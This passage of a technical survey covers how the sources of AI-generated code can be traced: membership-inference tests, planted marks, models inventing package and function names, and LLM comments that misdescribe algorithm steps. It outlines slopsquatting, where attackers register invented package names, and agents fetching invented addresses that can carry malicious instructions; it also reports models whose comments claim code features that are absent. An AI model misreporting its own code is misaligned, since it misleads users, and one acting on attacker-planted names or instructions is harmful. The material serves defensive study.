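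The likely explanation is length, since the non-members averaged 25 lines and the members 14, and a model predicts long functions more easily because it has more context. SynPrune's published rule also classifies a function as a member if its surprise is *high*, which contradicts the idea behind the method and may be a misprint. However, SynPrune missed at most 19% of the members with up to 55 tokens but 66 to 87% of the longer ones, which is consistent with a test that mostly picks out short functions. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

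### Membership or date?

Critics argue that many of these tests detect differences in date or style. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that a test should do no better than chance if it never consults the model. On one popular benchmark, however, the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from after 2023. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program that looked only at which words occurred identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

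Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* that the date of the non-member code affects test results. Their benchmark, CodeSnitch, contains 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. In one experiment, they kept the same 600 members and eight models but replaced the non-members with newer code. The average AUC of the simple surprise test rose from 0.578 with the original non-members to 0.629 with code from late 2025 and 0.738 with code from 2026. Since only the non-members changed, the newer code must have been easier to tell apart from the members.

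Another result supports the same conclusion. In the main Python experiment, the surprise test scored highest on the two CodeLlama models, at about 0.65, although no public documentation confirms that CodeLlama was trained on the files assumed to be in its training data.

*SrDetection* (2026) notes that a repository's date is also a poor guide to whether its code is new, because programmers reuse code so widely. A file uploaded in 2025 may contain a function that models were trained on years earlier.

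Most tests do badly when the comparison is fairer. Wang and colleagues used models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the documents used in training before and after that point differed only by chance. None of the six tests did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the researchers say the GitHub portion of the data might be an exception.

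*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and matched members with non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 tests averaged 0.68, partly because some sets of mathematics exercises were unusually easy to detect. On code, the tests averaged 0.56 for Python and 0.59 for Java. A test called ReCaLL measures how the surprise changes when known non-members precede the file. It had averaged 0.80 on CodeSnitch's Python functions but scored 0.53 in *OLMo-Detect* on material from the main phase of training. Removing the matching changed scores by up to 0.42, raising some and lowering others, so a mismatch can also make a test look worse than it is.

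Two studies suggest that membership leaves a detectable trace. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) held a contest using whole code files, described in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*. They trained a classifier to separate members from non-members by their words and kept only the files it got wrong. The winning method, SERSEM, gives less weight to routine syntax, as SynPrune does, and also uses the model's activations. It scored 0.773 on StarCoder2 and 0.753 on a model the contestants had not seen, while all the other methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. However, the members and non-members came from different collections, so subtler differences in style may remain.

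Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues avoided this problem in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by choosing the training documents at random from a single pool of web text. For each test, they trained 128 reference models on different random halves of the pool. They checked whether the model under test behaved on a document more like the reference models trained on it or those that were not. The AUC reached 0.699 under normal training conditions. For a small model, it was 0.744 after two passes through half the data and 0.620 after one pass through all of it.

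This is good evidence that the trace is real, but the method takes far too much computation to use on a model like o1. SERSEM needs the model's parameters, which OpenAI keeps secret. Outsiders can use only the weaker tests, which still need token probabilities or a model that can fill gaps.

### How much a positive result means

The value of a positive result also depends on what share of the candidate files are members. Suppose a test catches 90% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. If 100 of 1,000 candidate files are members, the test would flag 90 members and 45 non-members, so two-thirds of the 135 flagged files would be members.

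The same calculation with published error rates looks worse:

| Test | Members flagged (of 100) | Non-members flagged (of 900) | Flagged files that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary test | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| ReCaLL on CodeSnitch | 28 | 45 | 38% |
| TraWiC on SantaCoder | 89 | 256 | 26% |
| Simple surprise test on CodeSnitch | 11 | 45 | 19% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more members, the files that were in the training data. If half the candidates were members, 95% of the files flagged by the hypothetical test would be members. But a file from a popular public library such as ChainerRL is probably in the training data anyway, so a positive result adds little information.

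A negative result is also weak evidence. At this threshold, the surprise test misses about nine in ten members. It may miss a file that was in the training data only as a Type 2 clone, with different names. In the CodeSnitch study, renaming variables and functions in the members lowered the surprise test's AUC on StarCoder2 from 0.608 to 0.548.

### Marks planted before publication

Programmers can prepare for such a test by planting a mark in their code before publishing it. Suppose a programmer generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and puts it in a comment. Later, the programmer checks which of the 1,000 strings a model assigns the highest probability in that comment. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. The unused strings have the same style and date as the planted one, so the test avoids the main objection to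 other tests, that such differences could explain the result.

The evidence so far mostly concerns marks spread through whole datasets. In *DuCodeMark* (2026), researchers trained SantaCoder, StarCoderBase and DeepSeek-Coder on marked and unmarked code. A statistical test detected the mark in the models trained on marked code, mostly with p-values below 0.00001, and found nothing significant in the others. A mark in one small repository would probably leave a much weaker trace among trillions of tokens. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 for detecting planted marks, but that figure comes from 36,000 simulated trials. The paper leaves tests on real models for future work.

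A developer can also remove marks before training. *DeCoMa* (2025) presents a method that looks for suspicious patterns in a code dataset and deletes every sample containing them. In *PuzzleMark*, Huang, Chen and Xiao (2026) say that most existing marks are vulnerable because they rely on two features that always appear together. They propose hiding the mark in the way variable names are joined, and placing it in code complex enough to conceal it. Marks cannot help with code that is already public, such as the possible sources of o1's program.

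### Disclosure rules

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market, such as o1. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the names of large public datasets and a list of the websites that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top 10% of domains.

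A company's summary of its training data might confirm that the company collected code from GitHub, but it would not list the repositories or files. A summary that names a public dataset such as The Stack v2 is more useful, because anyone can search the dataset for the file. Even then, the company may have removed the file during cleaning, as happened to 1,866 of the SantaCoder test files.

### From membership to source

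Even a reliable test would not show where a piece of generated code came from, because a document can be in the training data and have little influence on the output. Ruis and colleagues found this with arithmetic answers.

A file that is easy to detect does not seem more likely to turn up in the model's output. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well their test detected a document and how easily they could extract its text from the model.

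A membership test checks whether a file was in a model's training data, without examining the code the model generated. If it identified Asadi and Littman's paper as a member, that result would apply equally to o1's SARSA program and everything else o1 has written, so it would not show that the program came from the paper.

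## Packages and functions that do not exist

Generated code sometimes depends on a component that doesn't exist, such as a package missing from every registry or a function that its library doesn't contain. Such a component has no original to trace, although its name may still come from the training data, for example from an error in a tutorial.

Researchers have studied invented packages most thoroughly. A package is a bundle of code that a programmer installs with a single command. For example, `pip install numpy` downloads the numpy package from PyPI, Python's public registry. JavaScript has a similar registry, npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker may be able to publish one under that name.

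### How an invented name arises

Many package names follow patterns. For example, add-ons for the testing tool pytest have names such as `pytest-cov` and `pytest-mock`. When a user asks for an add-on with an unusual purpose, a model may write `pytest-` followed by a word for that purpose, and the name looks right whether or not the package exists.

*Slopsquatting*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, covers eleven models from 2024 and 2025 that wrote code for 100 web programming tasks. Most programs contained no invented packages, but the models invented two to four for some tasks that required several new libraries at once. Many of the invented names combined word parts that often occur together in real package names.

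Models also confuse packages with modules, the units that a program loads with an `import` statement. The two often have different names. For example, `import cv2` loads a module from the package `opencv-python`, and `import PIL` loads one from `Pillow`. A program that uses a package nearly always contains the import statement but seldom the install command, so the module's name probably appears more often in training data. A model asked what to install may therefore give the module's name instead of the package's.

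Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests that models from different companies make the same mistake because tutorials call a package by its module name or an informal name. Models make a related error with the JavaScript framework Ember because some of its modules have names that look like npm package names but ship only inside Ember's main package.

Other invented names belong to real packages in another language. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) found that 8.7% of the nonexistent Python packages were real JavaScript packages. Recent deletion from PyPI could explain only 0.17% of the names, and only 13% were within two characters of a real name, close enough to be misspellings. Nearly half differed from every real name by at least six characters.

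### Why the model answers anyway

A model could reply that it knows of no suitable package, but only before it starts writing a name. After `pip install pytest-`, softmax spreads all the probability over the possible next tokens, and almost any of them will lead to a package name.

Training can also encourage guessing. Suppose developers give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission that it doesn't know. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so training favors the guess. If developers deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.125 points on average, and admitting ignorance would score higher.

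The prompt may also prevent a model from answering that it has no package to name. When Spracklen and colleagues asked models to list packages, they required the response to begin with a package name, so there was no correct answer for a program that needed no outside package.

A model's activations can contain information about its uncertainty that doesn't appear in its text. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that internal states predict, before the model writes any tokens, whether it will decline to answer. According to *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025), signs of hallucination are detectable before the text is complete. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) reports that this also works for code, though with limited accuracy. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based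 Code Generation* (2026) reviews classifiers trained on such signals. These classifiers predict errors well in the subject area they were trained on, but one trained on trivia questions may not recognize a doubtful package name.

Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular package names were valid. Three of them correctly classified more than 75% of a mix of real names and names they had invented themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. This question is easier than the original task because "no" is an acceptable answer.

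The researchers then had two models check their own suggestions and retry up to five times if they judged a name invalid. The share of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 13.0% for a DeepSeek model but only from 26.3% to 25.5% for CodeLlama, so a model's ability to recognize its inventions helps less than one might expect from the 75% figure.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 open ones. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Each model wrote 19,200 code samples in Python, and all but two also wrote 19,200 in JavaScript, for a total of 576,000.

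Only about 7% of the output contained install commands, so the researchers got most package names by asking each model which packages its code needed and which would be useful for the task. They compared the answers with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on January 10, 2024.

Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. They included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for the OpenAI models and 21.7% for the open ones. These are the percentages for four of the models:

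| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek 6B | 16.6 | 24.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.1 | 35.7 |

Asking for a list may have raised some of these figures. In the Python install commands that CodeLlama 7B wrote without being asked, 16.2% of the packages did not exist, compared with 26.1% overall. The two figures were almost the same for GPT-4 Turbo.

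The models often repeated their inventions. The researchers picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. The model must give a high probability to a name that comes back every time, so restricting the models to their more probable tokens didn't help. Raising the temperature above 1 made invented packages much more common, and at the highest setting 31.8% of GPT-3.5's packages did not exist.

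### The 2026 replication

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions. It counts a package as nonexistent only if two separate checks of the live registry failed to find it on two consecutive days, or if somebody created it after the model had named it. The figures are percentages:

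| Model | Package mentions | Answers with at least one invention | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 4.38 | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 5.13 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 5.64 | 2.74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 5.51 | 2.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 5.95 | 2.67 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. An answer without code can't contain an invented package, but it doesn't help the user either.

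Churilov concludes that these models are about as reliable as the best commercial models of 2024 and that the gap between open and closed models has disappeared. The first conclusion is uncertain because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had rejected import statements as unreliable and mostly asked the models for the names. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them. These differences can't easily explain how much open models improved, although the test included only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2.

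Earlier versions of the paper made a serious error because they relied on import statements. A line such as `import cv2` is correct, but `cv2` is the name of a module rather than a package. Churilov looked up such names in lists of packages and counted the missing ones as invented.

Version 4 no longer counts a name that occurs only in import statements if a published table matches it to an existing package. The name still counts if a model's output also included a command to install it, because that command would fetch whatever package has exactly that name. This change removed 144 to 207 mentions per model and, together with smaller corrections, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

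All five models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's less uniform naming conventions may be responsible. Remaining miscounts could also explain some of the difference, since the table covers only about 1,157 common modules and the correction applies only to Python.

Version 4 also identifies 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. The earlier figure was 127, but 26 names on the old list turned out to be correct imports. The 104 names make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of the mentions. More than half differ from a registered package's name by one character, so they resemble real names much more closely than most of the 2024 inventions did.

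### Slopsquatting

An attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, note which nonexistent packages they recommend, and publish malicious software under one of those names. When a model later gives someone else the same recommendation, the install command succeeds and may run the attacker's code immediately. This attack is called slopsquatting, a play on typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation and says Andrew Nesbitt popularized it.

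Finding suitable names is cheap, since Churilov's 199,840 answers cost about $1,160. An attacker could use a name that several models share to reach customers of different companies. The registries block some names, including four of the 16 shared JavaScript names, which begin with a prefix that Ember's developers control. For Python, PyPI's rules left only 41 names from Churilov's earlier list open to outsiders.

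Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22. Some may be malicious, but researchers and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers from using them.

The list of shared names was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which let Churilov test whether publishing names leads people to register them. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names were registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. The groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

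The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had contained malware before the registries removed them. It is unclear whether the models learned these names from the malicious packages or generated them independently.

### Functions, parameters and versions

Invented functions are less useful to attackers than invented packages, because an outsider can't add a function to somebody else's library. But they seem to break code more often. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three sets of Python tasks that require libraries. Depending on the model and the tasks, between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used features that did not exist.

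One answer set up `CountVectorizer`, a word-counting tool in the scikit-learn library, with an option called `punctuation_pattern`. The tool has no such option, but it has one called `token_pattern`, so the model seems to have continued a naming pattern here too.

The upper end of this range is probably too high. The researchers counted four kinds of error message, including type errors, which occur when a program passes the wrong kind of data to a real function. In a sample they checked by hand, unclear task descriptions had caused more than a third of the errors in two of the three task sets. The models were also old or small, including Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and an open model with 2 billion parameters.

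Whether a feature exists can depend on the version of the library. Another of the study's examples is `use_line_collection`, an option for a type of chart in the plotting library Matplotlib. Older versions accepted it, so a model that uses it may have learned it from older code. In that case, the option has a source even though it no longer works.

There is little evidence on how often models invent version numbers. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,595 failed actions by a coding agent and attributed only four to a wrong version of a package or of Python. This count does not show how often models name a version that never existed.

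### Agents that run code and read documentation

The 9,595 failures are actions that depended on something missing from the agent's environment. They come from 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, an open-source agent that repairs Python software, which contained 120,801 actions in total. Wrong file paths were the largest group of failures. A missing package or module accounted for 2,346, and a missing function or other name inside a package or module accounted for 1,677. Together, these two groups made up about 3.3% of all actions.

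For example, the agent tried to import `DVC` from the real package `dvc`, which contains nothing by that name. But not every such failure was an invention. Some packages may have existed but not been installed, and in one case the agent wrote `env` where the module had `Env`. About four in five of the runs had failed at their task, and failed runs contained more of these errors, so a more typical sample would probably have a lower rate.

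An agent usually gets an error message and can try again. When it recovered, it typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, it never successfully retried the action.

Park tested whether agents invent fewer packages than models working alone. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invented roughly half as many. The programming assistant Cursor, which Park connected to current documentation and live web search, did better still but occasionally invented a name. Sometimes it found a JavaScript package while searching and recommended it for Python.

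These results come from only ten tasks, which Park chose because models working alone had invented the most packages on them. Some of those high counts were probably due to chance, so just repeating the tasks with the same models might have produced fewer invented packages. The real benefit may therefore be smaller than Park's comparison suggests.

Agents also guess web addresses. A user may ask for a code repository by name, but its GitHub address also includes the owner's name. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories, and some coding assistants then downloaded from the invented addresses. An attacker who registers such an address can give the assistant malicious instructions.

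### Looking up the name

The simplest check is to look up the package in the registry. If it is missing, the install command will fail. Even if it is there, it may be the wrong package or one that an attacker has published.

Schipper's blog post *Slopsquatting* (2026) gives a harmless example. A model asked for a tool that extracts tables from PDF files may recommend `tabula`. PyPI has a package of that name, but it formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`.

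Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to identify suspicious packages as well as missing ones. They had small open models answer 300 programming prompts and used a classifier to examine the packages that did exist. Their system raised 179 alarms, 90 of them for packages already on PyPI. They conclude that a lookup alone would have missed half the problem.

However, 54 of those 90 alarms involved six names that are also the module names of well-known packages, including `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`. The system reads import statements, so many of these alarms may have been for correct code. Churilov had to correct the same error. The classifier also relied mainly on how many maintainers a package lists and whether it links to GitHub. An attacker could easily add a link.

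A system can also check that packages exist while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes monitoring meant to prevent nonexistent package names altogether. Like any existence check, this can't guarantee that the model chooses the right package.

### Type checkers

A type checker reads a program without running it and compares each function call with a description of the library, which can reveal a missing function or option. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common Python type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and a simpler method of their own. These tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the errors caused by nonexistent features.

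Mypy and Pyright sometimes flagged an error for the wrong reason. In a sample from one task set, they together flagged 57% of the errors but gave the right reason for only 38%. In a sample from another, they flagged 19% and gave the right reason for 4%.

After examining the sample by hand, the researchers estimated that even an ideal checker of this kind could catch only 48.5 to 77% of the errors, depending on the task set. In Python, a value's type can depend on data that the checker does not have. Library descriptions are also incomplete. For example, NumPy's function for random choice requires a one-dimensional array, but the description that the checkers used left this out, so they missed a call that passed it a list of pairs.

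### Running the code

Running a program reveals a missing function only if the program reaches the line that calls it. For example, an optimization program might call a function only for large maps, so a test with a small map would not reveal that the function is missing.

A program that runs may still be wrong. On one set of tasks, Miranda-Pena and colleagues used o3-mini to repair GPT-4's faulty answers. The share of answers that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that was correct rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. A successful run also can't show whether the comments describe the algorithm accurately.

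This check may come too late for packages, because installing one can run its code. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted wrong package names in setup files. Agents tried to install the wrong package 91 times, and in 68 of those they pointed out the problem only afterward.

A model can also invent a package when it suggests a fix for an error. A program written by OpenAI's Deep Research crashed when Park tried to run it. To fix the problem, the assistant recommended installing a package that did not exist.

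Shan and colleagues built a tool that checks an agent's actions before they run. It extracts the files, packages and functions that an action needs and looks for them in the agent's environment. In a test with 2,508 actions, it caught 72% of the faulty ones, and 94% of its warnings were correct. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds. The tool missed many requirements that were only implicit in an action, such as the options of a function call. If an attacker's package were already installed, the tool would find it and let the action proceed.

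### Reading the documentation

Retrieval can add the names of real packages to the prompt. Spracklen and colleagues added five suggestions from a database of popular packages to each prompt, and the share of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 12.2% for the DeepSeek model and from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama.

Fine-tuning on valid answers worked better, lowering DeepSeek's rate to 2.7%. But the model's success rate on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

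Documentation can itself contain names that nobody has registered. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, relays a news report about researchers who scanned 6,214 websites of large companies and defense contractors. They checked the files that companies publish to help AI agents use their products. On 120 of the sites, these files pointed to packages or web domains that did not exist.

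The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless test packages that would contact them after installation. The first response came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had carried out some of the installations. The agents took these names from the companies' own instructions rather than inventing them.

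## Algorithm steps that are misdescribed or have no known source

Anyone can look up a package in a registry, but there is no registry for the steps of an algorithm. A program can run and give good answers even if a step named after a real technique does something else, or a comment describes a step that the code doesn't contain.

Simulated annealing, one of the ten algorithms in Chacón Sartori and Blum's traveling salesman study, offers a simple example. It starts with some tour and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that shortens the tour, and accepts one that lengthens it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls during the search, so the program accepts many bad changes early on, which helps it escape from poor tours, and very few at the end. The rule for lowering $T$ is the cooling schedule. A model might write any of these lines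 for it:

```python
T = T / (1 + beta * T)              # Lundy-Mees cooling
T = alpha * T                       # Lundy-Mees cooling
T = T / (1 + beta * T)              # Lundy-Mees cooling, reheats when stuck
T = T / (1 + beta * T * rejected)   # cools faster after rejected moves
```

The first line uses a known technique correctly. The second line has the name of a known technique, but its code multiplies by a fixed factor, which is a different technique called geometric cooling. The comment on the third line describes reheating, which the code doesn't do. The last line also uses the number of consecutive rejected moves, a rule that possibly nobody has published.

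These four cases look alike when the program runs, because in each one the temperature falls and the program returns a valid tour. Chacón Sartori and Blum checked for crashes and invalid tours, so all four lines would have passed their validation.

### Checking the Lundy-Mees label

DeepSeek-R1's version of simulated annealing did better than the original and the other four rewrites. Chacón Sartori and Blum report that it uses the "Lundy-Mees adaptive cooling schedule" and starts from a nearest-neighbor tour, which always goes to the closest unvisited city. The better starting tour could explain the improvement, so the results don't confirm that the code uses the Lundy-Mees schedule. That name may have come from R1 itself, because the prompt told every model to name the technique behind each change. Chacón Sartori and Blum print code from the other three rewrites they discuss in detail, but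 none from this one.

The schedule goes back to Lundy and Mees (1986), in *Convergence of an annealing algorithm*. An optimization library on Docs.rs, a site with documentation for the programming language Rust, gives the formula as

$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{T}{1+\beta T}, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac{1}{T_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{T} + \beta$$

This is a restatement, so a careful check would also consult the 1986 paper. The second form can be tested without relying on comments or variable names, by printing the temperature after every reduction. If $1/T$ always rises by the same amount, the program uses Lundy-Mees cooling. If each temperature is the same fraction of the previous one, the cooling is geometric.

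The two schedules behave very differently. After tuning, R1's program had a starting temperature of 50, a final temperature of 0.048 and a cooling rate of 0.8777. Geometric cooling at that rate takes 54 reductions to reach the final temperature. Lundy-Mees cooling covers the same range in the same number of reductions if $\beta$ is about 0.385:

| Reductions | Geometric | Lundy-Mees |
|---|---|---|
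| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 0.26 |
| 27 | 1.48 | 0.096 |
| 54 | 0.044 | 0.048 |

After ten temperature reductions, the geometric version still accepts 69% of changes that make the tour 5 units longer, while the Lundy-Mees version accepts almost none.

The number of moves at each temperature also matters. In a lecture example from the University of Southern Denmark, geometric cooling multiplies the temperature by 0.95 and then holds it for $n(n-1)$ moves, or 9,702 moves for 99 cities. Programs with Lundy-Mees cooling usually lower the temperature after every move and use a much smaller $\beta$.

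The tuned cooling rate isn't evidence for geometric cooling, because the prompt required the models to keep the main function's inputs. R1's program would have accepted a cooling rate even if it never used one. It might also have used the rate in place of $\beta$, which would be a fault because a higher rate makes geometric cooling slower but a higher $\beta$ makes Lundy-Mees cooling faster. With $\beta$ at 0.8777, the program would reach its final temperature after only 24 reductions.

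The word "adaptive" is another reason to look at the code. The Rust library lists adaptive cooling as a separate option, which adjusts the temperature according to how many moves the program accepts. The Lundy-Mees formula uses only the current temperature and a constant. Chacón Sartori and Blum may have used the word loosely, or R1's program may not use Lundy-Mees cooling. The line of the released program that updates the temperature would show which method it uses.

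### Comments that describe more than the code does

R1's genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of tours and combines them to make new ones, begins with a comment that lists five improvements. The first is to include some nearest-neighbor tours in the starting population, and the code that Chacón Sartori and Blum print from this program does this.

Even this improvement may be smaller than it appears. According to the comment, nearest-neighbor tours make up 20% of the population. At the tuned population size of 58, the code creates 11, or 19%, which is close enough. But if the function that builds them always starts from the same city, all 11 tours will be identical, and the program will have gained only one good tour.

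The other items on the list need different checks. One is "adaptive operator selection". The original program switches at random between two ways of combining tours, with equal probability. To be adaptive, R1's version would have to change the probabilities depending on which method was working better, and printing them during a run would show whether it does. Another item is 2-opt, a local search that reverses a stretch of the tour if that makes the tour shorter. A program can define a 2-opt function without ever calling it, so counting the calls would show whether it is used. The last item, "diversity preservation mechanisms", is too vague for anyone to show that it is missing.

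People misdescribe code too. Chacón Sartori and Blum say that a fragment of a rewritten exact method uses an efficient array-based data structure and slicing, Python's way of taking out part of a list. The lines they print build and sort an ordinary list, with no slicing. They also attribute the fragment to o1, although the passage is about R1's program.

### A selection rule from GPT-4o

*Improving Existing Optimization Algorithms with LLMs* (Chacón Sartori and Blum, 2025), first released as a preprint, describes an earlier experiment in which a step with no known source appeared. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a C++ program of about 400 lines written by an expert. The program looks for a network's maximum independent set, the largest set of nodes in which no two are directly connected.

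It uses a method called Construct, Merge, Solve & Adapt (CMSA), which Blum and three colleagues introduced in 2016. CMSA repeats four steps:

1. It constructs several sets of unconnected nodes, partly at random.
2. It merges the nodes in these sets into a smaller subproblem.
3. It runs an exact solver on the subproblem, within a time limit.
4. It updates the age of each node. A node enters the subproblem with age 0 and grows older when the solver leaves it out of the solution. CMSA removes nodes that get too old.

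Nodes outside the subproblem have an age of −1.

The original program builds a set by adding one node at a time and ruling out that node's neighbors. With a certain probability, it picks the available node with the fewest neighbors. Otherwise, it picks randomly from a short list of candidates. The choice doesn't depend on age.

When asked for possible improvements, GPT-4o suggested choosing nodes by a combination of age and degree (the number of neighbors). The preprint describes this exchange through a fictional researcher, but the conference slides present it as a conversation with GPT. The published paper shows only a later prompt, in which the user tells GPT-4o to consider age, so someone who reads only that paper could easily think the idea came from the user.

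GPT-4o's explanation was weaker than its suggestion. It described a node's age as how long or how often the node had been in the subproblem, but age reflects how often the solver has left the node out. It also recommended increasing ages over time, which CMSA does by definition.

The new rule gives each node $v$ a weight and turns the weights into probabilities:

$$w(v) = \frac{1}{2+\text{age}(v)} + \frac{1}{1+\text{degree}(v)}, \qquad P(v) = \frac{w(v)}{\sum_u w(u)}$$

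GPT-4o had written $1+\text{age}$ as the denominator of the first fraction. All ages start at −1, so the denominator was zero for every node. In C++, dividing a decimal number by zero normally gives infinity and doesn't stop the program. The total weight would also have been infinite, and infinity divided by infinity is not a valid probability. A test that only checked whether the program ran might have missed this. The researchers found the error and changed the 1 to a 2.

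### Three descriptions of one choice

The rule has a random part and a deterministic part. In the random part, the program draws a node according to the probabilities $P$, so a node with a higher weight is more likely to be chosen. The preprint and the published paper both define the deterministic part with "argmin", which selects the node with the lowest probability. This contradicts their explanation that the weights favor nodes with low age and few neighbors. The definition would make sense if the intended function was "argmax", which selects the node with the highest probability.

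In the slides, however, Chacón Sartori and Blum describe the deterministic part differently again. There, the program takes the node with the fewest neighbors, as the original did, and age plays no role. An example with four available nodes shows how much this matters:

| Node | Age | Neighbors | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 9 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 34% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 31% |
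| C | 0 | 4 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 22% |
| D | 3 | 4 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 13% |

The program takes D with "argmin", A with "argmax", and B with the rule on the slides. "Argmin" is most likely a misprint, since it would make the deterministic part counteract the random one. Deciding between the other two is harder and requires checking the C++ function. Anyone who reimplemented the rule from the published formula could get a different algorithm from the one that Chacón Sartori and Blum tested.

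The weights also often make age matter more than degree. Choosing node A would rule out its nine neighbors, but A still beats B because A isn't in the subproblem yet. The rule therefore steers the search toward nodes the solver hasn't recently considered.

According to the slides, the random part of the original program already gave each node a weight of $1/(1+\text{degree})$, but the program's C++ code, as published in the paper, draws a position from the candidate list without calculating any weights. GPT-4o added only the age term if the slides are right, or the whole weighting scheme if the code is.

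### Results on 1,440 networks

In *Optimizing the Optimizer*, the published version of the study, Chacón Sartori and Blum tested the programs on three types of random network, with four sizes from 500 to 2,000 nodes and four densities. They used 30 networks for each combination of type, size and density, 1,440 in total. They tuned the settings of the original program and the new versions on 48 other networks. Each program then ran once on every test network, for 150 to 600 seconds depending on the network's size.

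The version with the age rule ranked significantly better than the original on all three types of network, and its advantage grew on larger and denser ones. In two examples that the researchers followed over time, it quickly found larger sets than the original had found by the end of its run. This is good evidence that the new function helps with this problem, but the study covers only one problem and one model, and the comparison can't show which part of the function was responsible.

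The researchers also asked GPT-4o to make the C++ code faster without changing its logic. At one point the result crashed with a memory error. The corrected code ran, but it was not noticeably faster and found no better solutions. One of its lines has a comment that describes more than the code does:

```cpp
// Aligned vector to optimize cache usage
alignas(BLOCK_SIZE) std::vector<int> active_vertices;
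```

A processor reads memory in blocks, usually of 64 bytes, and it can help if a list of numbers starts at the beginning of a block. But `alignas` positions only the `active_vertices` object, a C++ vector that contains little more than the address of its numbers. The numbers are stored in a separate area of memory, which could start anywhere that C++ normally allows. The line compiles and does no harm, so ordinary tests would not show that the comment is misleading.

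### The entropy version

Chacón Sartori and Blum then asked GPT-4o for a more diverse search, and it proposed using entropy, a measure of how evenly probabilities are spread:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\ln P(v), \qquad P_H(v) = \frac{P(v)+H}{\sum_u P(u)+H}$$

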